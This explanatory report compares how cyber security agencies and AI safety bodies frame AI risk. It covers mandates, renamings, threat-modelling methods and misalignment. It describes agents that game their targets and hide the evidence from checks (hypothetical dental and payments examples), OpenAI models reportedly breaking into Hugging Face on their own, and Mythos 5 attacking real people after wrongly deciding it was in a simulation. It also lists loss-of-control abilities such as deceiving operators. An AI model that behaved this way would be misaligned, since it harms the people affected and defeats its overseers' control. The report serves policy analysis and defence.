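# AI Guidance from Cybersecurity Agencies and from Safety Regulators: What Differs

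## The agencies that write AI guidance, and what safety and security mean

Two groups of public bodies with different jobs write government guidance on artificial intelligence (AI). Cyber agencies defend computer systems, often from inside an intelligence service, and their guidance covers how to build, buy and run AI without letting attackers in. Standards bodies, testing institutes and regulators have wider concerns: whether an AI system works as it should, whether it treats people unfairly and, more recently, whether anyone can keep the most capable systems under control. Both groups now write for the same companies about the same products.

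The agencies' documents differ in legal force. Guidance is advice that an organisation may follow or ignore. A standard is an agreed specification that an organisation can check its products or practices against, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A regulation is legally binding, usually with a penalty for breaking it. Nearly everything that cyber agencies publish on AI is guidance, as is much of what safety regulators publish.

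### The cyber agencies

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The government formed it in 2016 from parts of MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and it remains part of GCHQ. It writes for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps victims of attacks recover. It also led the work on guidelines for secure AI development that agencies from 18 countries endorsed in November 2023, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*.

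Australia's counterpart, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), has closer ties to the armed forces. It is a statutory agency in the Defence portfolio and reports to the defence minister. By law, it collects foreign signals intelligence, supports military operations, disrupts cybercrime abroad, and advises government departments, businesses and individuals on cyber security. The agency's *ASD's purpose* also lists offensive cyber operations, which means attacking other people's systems on the government's orders.

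The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre) opened in 2018 as part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Its readers include federal departments, the operators of banks and telephone networks, and the general public, according to its *About the Cyber Centre*.

Two agencies do this work in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) combines foreign signals intelligence with cybersecurity, but its guidance has a narrower readership than that of the British, Australian and Canadian agencies. It looks after "national security systems", the government networks that carry classified or military information, and the companies that supply the armed forces. Its AI unit is called the Super Intelligence Security Center, but it deals with ordinary AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the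 Pentagon* that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

Unlike the other agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is civilian. ITPro's *What is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* likens its work to the NCSC's but notes that CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, while the NCSC is a division of GCHQ. CISA can also issue binding directives, but only to part of the government. For example, its directive on cloud services applies to federal civilian agencies, and CISA only encourages everyone else to read it.

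At four of the five agencies, the people who advise on defending AI share a parent organisation with people who spy on foreign networks. This gives the advisers an advantage, because they can learn more about what capable attackers do than most standards bodies can. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* advertises "a hacker mindset" as something the agency brings to defence. But the connection to spying also gives the advisers reasons to withhold some of what they know.

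### Standards bodies, testers and regulators

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry but does not regulate it. Its AI testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with new federal terminology. Most of the centre's published work carries the name CAISI.

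NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, all of which rely on voluntary cooperation. The centre signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a body that many people would place on the safety side has instructions to argue against some regulators.

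The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition authority, can take legal action against most companies, though not banks or airlines, for unfair or deceptive practices. It also publishes advice to help businesses follow the law and consumers spot those who break it. That law is decades older than modern AI, and the FTC's powers were not designed around frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The law applies to AI developers much as it does to other companies, so the FTC can pursue a developer for lying about how safe its product is.

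Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it tests leading models before and after their release. Its main readers are ministers and officials in the UK and allied countries, and other researchers, who can use its free testing tools. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and strengthened its focus on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). It still studies whether AI systems behave as intended and how people can oversee those that do not.

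The institute cannot order anyone to change or withhold a model. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The department argued that the institute was needed because most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, outsiders could not verify the results, and only governments could run tests that require very sensitive national security information.

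The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, the EU's executive. It writes mainly for AI companies and the national authorities of the member states. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the office enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself with access to the source code, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

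The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its staff is small for the job. A Commission official quoted by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, put the total at 145, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance.

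Few bodies are true safety regulators for frontier AI. Of NIST, the FTC, the AI Security Institute and the AI Office, only the AI Office can compel developers under a law written with general-purpose models in mind, and even it does not license models before release as a medicines agency licenses drugs. "Safety bodies" is a convenient name for the four, but not all of them regulate, and their work is not limited to safety. Comparing cyber agencies with "safety regulators" therefore often means comparing them with organisations that write standards or run tests and that, like the cyber agencies, have to rely on persuasion.

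### The test of intent

AI safety usually means protection against harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it, while AI security means protection against harm that someone causes on purpose, by attacking an AI system or by using one to attack. A chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem. It has a security problem if it reads a web page and obeys instructions that an attacker hid there, which is called prompt injection.

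Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), three computer scientists at Ohio State University, set out this test in detail in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, keeping its secrets confidential, its workings unaltered and its service available.

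They explain why the difference matters with an example from communication theory. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, she adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. This works well against noise but fails against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it, calculates a new checksum and sends both on. To catch Eve's changes, Alice needs a calculation that uses a secret key only she and Bob hold. The damage to the message may be identical in both cases, but only Eve responds to the check, so a defence that suits one threat can be useless against the other.

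People who work in security begin with a threat model, a structured account of what could cause harm, how, and to what. Lin and colleagues say that any security problem has three elements: an asset worth protecting, such as a model or its training data; an adversary who wants to steal, damage or misuse it; and a vulnerability, or weakness, that the adversary can exploit.

A system can have either safety or security without the other. A self-driving car may drive well but be open to remote hacking, and a medical AI may keep patient records secure but give wrong results for some groups of patients. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, as when an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes. Safety equipment therefore needs security too, because an attacker could disable an unprotected emergency shutdown switch. The 2023 guidelines led by the NCSC follow the same reasoning in treating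 cyber security as a precondition of AI safety.

Official usage is looser than the definitions. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, a government-backed survey of the research, counts malicious use as a safety matter. They trace this usage to the field's early concern with protecting humanity from very powerful AI, whatever the cause of the harm. The NSA describes AI security broadly, as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". Taken alone, that phrase would also cover an AI system that does the wrong thing without being attacked, but the NSA's next sentence narrows the scope to digital attacks, thefts and damage.

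### Where misalignment falls

The test of intent works worst for misalignment, where an AI system, of its own accord, pursues goals or uses means that its developers or users did not intend.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with little human intervention. Suppose a dental practice has one manage its bookings and tells it to keep the average wait under two weeks. The booking software measures each wait from the day a patient's name goes on the list. After some busy days, the agent stops adding names and asks callers to ring again next month. The average recorded wait drops to six days. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

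Nobody broke into the practice's computers or wanted to turn away people with toothache, so by the test of intent this is a safety failure. Lin and colleagues also put misaligned objectives under safety, along with malfunctions, biases and design flaws. But the agent leaves out the names that would worsen the average, whereas malfunctioning software would lose names at random.

If the manager started comparing the list with the telephone log, she would catch a malfunction, because it would carry on as before. An agent still working towards a low average might begin to log those calls as general enquiries, much as Eve recalculates the checksum. It could do this without malice if it had a target and some way of finding out what the check measures.

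The label matters because it tends to decide who looks at a problem, and how. Lin and colleagues frame the safety question around "non-adversarial environments", and their examples of adversaries are all people, namely hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. A security reviewer at the dental practice could list the patient list as the asset and the flaw in how the software counts as the vulnerability, then write "none" under adversary. A safety tester who tried the agent on a hundred ordinary days might find nothing if the behaviour appears only when the diary is full.

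More capable systems could do more harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The dental manager is far from this, since she can switch her agent off. The UK science department's 2023 paper listed abilities that might lead to loss of control: deceiving human operators, replicating without human help, and adapting to human attempts to intervene. Network defenders would recognise the list, because a skilled intruder does all of these things.

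An incident in July 2026 fit both descriptions. Two OpenAI models, working autonomously, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. Soares reports that experts saw in it both the risk of losing control over advanced systems and the risk of models being used for cyberattacks.

The comparison between the two kinds of agency therefore has to establish whether people trained to look for an attacker overlook an AI system that goes wrong without one. Their habits, such as expecting resistance and granting no more access than a task requires, might instead help them catch such a system more reliably than people who expect accidents.

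## Which harms fall within each agency's mandate

Agencies write guidance about the harms they are responsible for preventing. CISA's job is to defend networks, so an analyst there who noticed that a hiring tool was rejecting older applicants would have no CISA document to put the finding in. A harm's absence from an agency's guidance therefore doesn't mean that its staff consider it unimportant. Security staff are more likely to notice an AI system that misbehaves on its own if their employers ask them to look for one.

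### AI as a target, a weapon and a defence

Cybersecurity agencies write about AI systems as targets of attack, as tools for attacking something else, and as tools for protecting networks.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that American AI models had become targets. According to the NSA, companies based in China were "distilling" them on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which transfers much of the stronger model's ability without anyone stealing a file. In separate guidance on AI agents, CISA and partner agencies advise organisations not to give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent with such access could do a lot of damage if someone hijacked it or if it went wrong on its own, so this part of the agencies' work comes closest to addressing misalignment.

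The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a three-page statement of 22 June, deals mostly with the other two roles. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Leaders from six agencies signed the statement. Five of the agencies are already described above, and the sixth is New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of that country's signals intelligence agency. The leaders told company boards that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* noted that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced two months before the statement that its Mythos models were unprecedentedly good at finding software vulnerabilities.

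The leaders argued that AI lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. If a company installs security updates only once a month, AI makes it more likely that someone will exploit a new flaw before the next update. The leaders recommended five actions: cut unnecessary access and outside connections, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for breaches. They acknowledged that none of these was new. They also urged defenders to use AI themselves to find weaknesses earlier and spot unusual behaviour on their networks.

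By the autumn, attackers were using AI much as the leaders had predicted. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI in which AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached.

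According to CISA, the frameworks let attackers try more organisations, and more routes into each one, in the same amount of time, but give them no new techniques or kinds of weakness to exploit. Most of the advice is therefore familiar: taking systems off the public internet, installing updates, using phishing-resistant logins, segmenting networks, and applying least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. A smaller part is specific to automated attacks, such as watching for sudden bursts of activity and for disabled security tools.

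In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos welcomed the alert but thought it came late. He said the government should also pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators, such as water utilities, could share.

Both the June statement and the November alert deal with AI that people direct, either to attack or to defend. Neither document covers bias or models that misbehave unprompted, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face four months before CISA's alert. The alert is about criminals' tools, so it is weak evidence of what else CISA worries about. Much of its advice would also hinder an AI intruder acting without human direction, since an update that fixes a vulnerability stops any attacker from exploiting it. But a company would need other guidance on what to do if its own agent went wrong.

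### How Britain's Safety Institute became the Security Institute

British prime minister Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

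Kyle explained the change in a UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later he explained it to Parliament in a written statement, Kyle (2025), *AI Security Institute*, and in a letter, Kyle (2025), to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. All three describe the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications" and give the same examples: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-made images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

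Bias and freedom of speech were out of scope, but Kyle's wording varied. In the letter he wrote that the institute "will not focus on" them, which sounds like a decision. In the written statement he wrote that its work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name matched the priorities its staff had always had, which would mean he had removed nothing from its scope.

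Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias in other ways. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance (checking whether an AI system is fit to use).

Kyle also allowed for misalignment. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote in both documents that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this possibility.

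Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from the AI Security Institute's scope. The government had earlier committed the AI Security Institute to tackling such harms, and he thought it unclear whether there was still a plan to address them elsewhere. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting these harms could turn the public against the technology.

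Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected instead to the partnership with the defence laboratory and did not mention bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models for defence. Such models have cyber vulnerabilities, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that officials would test the models superficially, "under the banner of security", and pass them before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships, but the press release that announced the AI Security Institute's new name also announced a government partnership with Anthropic.

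The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compares an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether it is safe. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, thought the institute was already too preoccupied with risk. It wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology, according to ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025).

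Kyle said in the original press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, added that it had focused on security from the start.

### The institute's work since the change

Kyle's assurance has held up on misalignment. The institute's first grant programme under the new name offered researchers up to £200,000 each. It aimed to protect critical industries, prevent misuse, and ensure "oversight and control" of highly capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

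A larger fund, the Alignment Project, followed later in 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund began with £15 million from the institute and its partners. According to the UK government, by February 2026 it had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

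Applicants must address one of two problems set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. They can look for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when the systems attempt them, or for ways to design systems that don't attempt them. The first approach resembles network defence, where sensible defenders assume that someone will get in and limit what an intruder can do. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, justified the spending by telling DIGIT that misaligned, highly capable systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control", an argument that Sunak's original institute could also have made.

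The institute has also investigated misalignment in one of its own tests. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the victims rely on) against real people with no connection to the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the model in simulated copies of the task. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models had similar problems, though Mythos 5's were especially marked. Researchers who studied only malicious use would have had little reason to run these experiments, because nobody had wanted the attack.

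By the end of 2026 the AI Security Institute was advising the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on loss of control. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed him on the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). On 30 November, the day the institute published the letter, Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI. He also gave the institute the job of publishing proposed international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

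UK AISI has kept up its more conventional security work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. It also still does some research on social questions, and its featured work includes a study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people.

Kyle's assurance is less convincing on bias. The stated aims of the two funds do not include discrimination, and the government had said in advance that the institute would not focus on it. Sunak's words show that the institute was once committed to studying bias, but not how much research its staff had done, so Kyle may have withdrawn a commitment without ending much research. Birtwistle's objection holds in either case, because the commitment is gone and Kyle's replacements for it are much less specific.

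Intent is a poor explanation for which harms the British institute covers. A misaligned model and a biased hiring tool can both cause harm that nobody wanted, yet the institute works on the model and leaves the hiring tool to others. Its idea of security depends on how severe the harm could be. A model that escapes control could threaten the whole country, and the Alignment Project describes its subject as risks to "our collective security". The NCSC and its counterparts mostly use "security" to mean protection against attackers. The institute's change of name therefore brought it closer to the cyber agencies in vocabulary and partnerships than in the range of harms it studies.

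### The American institute's changes of name

Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST was responsible for understanding and defining AI's inherent risks and offering guidance on reducing them, according to PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*. According to NIST, the institute also tested models before release, jointly with its British counterpart.

Before the Trump administration chose a new name for the AI Safety Institute, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had sponsored a bipartisan bill for a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", according to Axios (2025). On 29 May 2025 the administration was still considering a name that kept the word "safety". A draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

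Within days Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had instead chosen the name CAISI, which leaves out the word "safety". NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and for "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial AI. Lutnick still imagined companies asking it "Is this a safe model?", but added that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

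Observers disagreed about how much had changed. SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy, reported that the department had changed the centre's priorities as well as its name. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission continued under a new name.

The centre's latest name change, to CAISSI in late 2026, is poor evidence of any change in its mission. Its list of duties is almost the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". An executive order has imposed that substitution across the federal government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA officials hurrying to make the same change.

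The centre's list of duties does not include the word "safety". NIST tells the centre's evaluators to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate that a model helps people write malicious code, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a more capable successor will escape human control. The break-ins of 2026 have, however, provided some evidence about how current models behave.

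The list also treats foreign and American systems differently. Staff are to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the systems of America's adversaries, but no duty mentions such behaviour in American systems. An American model that hid its conduct from its own developer would fall under the centre's general work on the security of AI systems, if it is covered at all.

In practice, the centre's staff have worked on more than the examples in the list. They have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a form of specification gaming, and about how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. Even so, misuse remains prominent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's latest draft on 24 November. The draft deals with measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. For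 instance, a researcher might compare how far two groups of novices get with a dangerous laboratory task when only one group has a chatbot.

The White House may also bring the centre closer to the government's cybersecurity officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to two White House officials, including the National Cyber Director.

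### Harms that no cyber agency claims

Discrimination, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unsafe advice fall outside the cybersecurity agencies' mandates unless an attacker is involved. Other bodies cover these harms in part, mostly under laws written without AI in mind.

The law protects people most strongly against discrimination. An employer who rejects people with a biased AI tool can break the same equality law as one who uses a biased written test. Some authorities are adding rules specific to AI, and PubKGroup notes that the Illinois Department of Human Rights has asked for comments on draft regulations for AI in employment. The two British programmes that Kyle named encourage better tools and better checks, but a rejected applicant would still have to seek a remedy at an employment tribunal, and she would first have to find out that the employer had used software to reject her.

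Emotional dependence fits the existing categories less well, because a lonely person may come to rely on a chatbot that nobody has attacked and that works as its maker intended. In the United States, the nearest fit is consumer protection law, and the FTC has opened inquiries into chatbot companies. In Britain, Kyle did not assign this harm to anyone in his statement or his letter. The AI Security Institute's research on persuasion touches on it but places no obligations on companies.

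Which agency handles unsafe advice depends on how a company sells the product and why the advice was wrong. Medical regulators oversee software sold for diagnosis or treatment, but people also ask general chatbots medical questions, which those products are not sold to answer. For these chatbots, the FTC can act only against the company's conduct, such as false claims about reliability, and the EU AI Office's small safety team is unlikely to take up a single wrong answer. A cyber agency would have a role only if an attack such as prompt injection caused the wrong answer.

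## How each side models what can go wrong

A safety engineer and a security analyst can study the same AI system and list different things that could go wrong, because they learn different methods. The engineer estimates how often each kind of harm will occur and how bad it will be, while the analyst imagines an opponent and works out the most damage that opponent could do. Neither method fully suits a misaligned system, like the dental practice's booking agent.

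### Probability times severity

Safety analysis begins with a list of hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm. The engineer estimates how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, multiplies the two figures, and adds up the results:

R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

R is the total risk, pᵢ is the probability of harm from hazard i over a given period, and sᵢ is the severity of that harm. If R is higher than the owner will tolerate, the engineer adds protection against the hazards that contribute most and recalculates R.

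In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applies this kind of scoring to AI. In one example, a language model writes biased text. She rates the severity as "critical", because the text could contribute to injuries or to serious errors affecting many people. She rates the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in 1,000 and one in ten.

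Khlaaf doubts, however, that anyone can yet estimate such probabilities well for AI. The estimates are most reliable for hardware, because parts wear out or break at random and a manufacturer can measure the average time between failures. Software failures are systematic, so the same fault causes a failure whenever the right conditions recur, until someone changes the design. Machine learning is harder still to assess, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns, so studying the design won't reveal how the model will behave.

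Even estimates of hardware failure rates can be badly wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

Khlaaf also warns against calling a system safe just because it does what its makers intended. A self-driving car may need to be in the correct lane before it turns, but it also needs a separate safety rule against crossing into a lane when that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. Without that rule, the car could do what its makers intended and still cause a crash.

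She recommends that assessors first write down the conditions in which a system should work, as the makers of self-driving cars do. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can list all their hazards, but an agent with one job in one company is much easier to assess.

### The worst an opponent can do

Security analysis starts from the three elements that Lin and colleagues describe: assets, adversaries and vulnerabilities. The analyst then traces the routes by which an adversary could reach each asset, often by drawing an attack tree with the adversary's goal at the top and ways of achieving it as branches. To steal from a company, for example, a criminal might forge an invoice, take over a supplier's email account or bribe a clerk. The defender has to consider every branch because the criminal needs only one to work.

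Past frequency says little about which branch an attacker will choose. A failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may happen every time once an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, therefore describe security as a minimax problem, in which the defender tries to make the worst outcome as mild as possible:

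minimise over d the value of [maximum over a of L(a, d)]

Here d is a set of defences, a is an attack, and L is the loss when that attack meets those defences. For each set of defences, the analyst looks for the most damaging attack. She then picks the set whose most damaging attack causes the smallest loss. The formula contains no probabilities.

*Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) gives a reason for leaving out a defender's estimates of the chance of attack, drawn from Cox's 2008 work on terrorism. Cox argued that these estimates are largely meaningless because attackers respond to what the defender does. If a company expects an attack and visibly tightens its defences, the attackers may go elsewhere, and the estimate will have been wrong because the company acted on it.

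Worst-case reasoning gives a defender little idea of when to stop spending, so in practice security staff bring probability back in. UK Government Security's *Performing a security risk assessment* gives the example of a criminal who uploads a document containing malicious code to a system for managing grants. It scores the impact at 3 and the likelihood at 4, and multiplies them to get a severity of 12, or "medium". The NCSC's risk guidance of June 2023 avoids prescribing one method for everything. According to JD Supra's *UK NCSC revises risk management guidance*, it offers a toolbox that includes threat modelling and attack trees, and covers ways of analysing both single components and whole systems.

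*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) offers a compromise between the two formulas. It gives accidents ordinary probabilities but treats attacks as choices. The defender estimates what each possible attack would be worth to the attackers, given the defences in place, and expects them to choose the most rewarding one. The forecast changes whenever the defences do, which deals with much of Cox's objection, but the method depends on the defender guessing correctly what the attackers want.

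### Three ways for a payments agent to lose money

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to approve 10,000 supplier payments a month, and the agent may misread invoices at random. If it wrongly approves 0.1% of payments, at £500 each, the company makes ten bad payments and loses £5,000 a month. An engineer would get the same figure by adding up p × s for all 10,000 payments, where p is the probability of a wrong approval (0.001) and s is the resulting loss (£500).

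Criminals may also send the agent forged invoices. If they get 40 payments of £50,000 through before anyone notices, they steal £2 million. The agent's error rate on ordinary invoices does not help estimate this loss, because the criminals design theirs to fool it.

The third possibility is that the agent is misaligned. Suppose the company rewards it for clearing the invoice queue, but 3% of the invoices should be held because, say, the goods never arrived. An invoice on hold stays in the queue, so the agent approves everything. It makes 300 wrong payments of £500 each, which cost the company £150,000.

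An engineer who had measured the 0.1% error rate in a trial, before the company introduced the reward, would have forecast a loss of £5,000, but the true figure would be 30 times higher. A security analyst who had listed only thieves as adversaries would not have forecast this loss.

Now suppose the company follows a sensible piece of security advice and stops the agent from approving any payment above £10,000.

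| Cause of the loss | Payments | Loss with no cap | Loss with a £10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 10 of £500 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Attackers | 40 of £50,000, or of £10,000 under the cap | £2,000,000 | £400,000 |
| Misaligned agent | 300 of £500 | £150,000 | £150,000 |

The cap cuts the attackers' takings by four-fifths if the company still notices the fraud after 40 payments. If it notices only when it checks its accounts at the end of the month, the attackers could send 200 invoices for £10,000 each and take the full £2 million. A security analyst would expect them to try this and would also want a limit on the daily total.

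The cap doesn't stop the misaligned agent's bad payments, because they are all far below it. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop legitimate invoices of the same size. A check on whether the company owes the money would reduce this loss. The payment system could refuse any invoice that lacks a matching order and delivery record, whatever the agent decides. If this check stopped 270 of the 300 bad payments, the loss would fall to £15,000.

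The company should also reward the agent as much for correctly holding an invoice as for correctly paying one. Someone would have to check a sample of decisions to know which were correct. A clerk who examined 100 random approvals would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad payment by the misaligned agent. If the only bad payments were random errors, her chance would be about 10%.

The attackers matter most if the company considers only the worst single event. But the misaligned agent loses £150,000 a month until somebody notices, or £1.8 million over a year. If attacks on this scale succeed only once in two years, the agent costs the company more than the criminals do. To divide its budget, the company therefore needs to estimate how often each kind of loss will occur, even though that estimate is least reliable for attacks.

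### How control fails, whatever the cause

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the cyber agencies' joint guidance on AI agents recommends, lets an analyst look for dangerous situations before considering who or what might cause them. Its premise is that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors gave false signals, as sensors of that kind do. The software's requirements did not mention these signals, so the software mistook them for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

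An STPA analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. At the invented company, one loss is financial, and one hazard is that the system pays invoices the company doesn't owe.

Next, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The finance manager sets the agent's targets and limits and can suspend it. The agent sends payment orders to the bank. The manager gets back a daily count of the invoices cleared.

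The analyst then considers four ways each order could be unsafe. A controller can fail to give the order when the situation requires it, give it when it would be harmful, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence, or let it run for too long or too short a time. For example, the agent might approve an invoice for goods that never arrived. The manager might suspend the agent too late, or raise its spending limit for the year-end rush and forget to lower it again.

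Finally, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe order to its possible causes. The agent might approve the invoice for missing goods because it misread a date, because a criminal forged a delivery note, or because its reward discourages holding invoices. The analyst lists all these causes under the same heading, so nobody needs to decide first whether a misaligned agent counts as an accident or an adversary. The diagram also shows that the manager sees only the number of invoices cleared, which improves as the agent's judgement gets worse.

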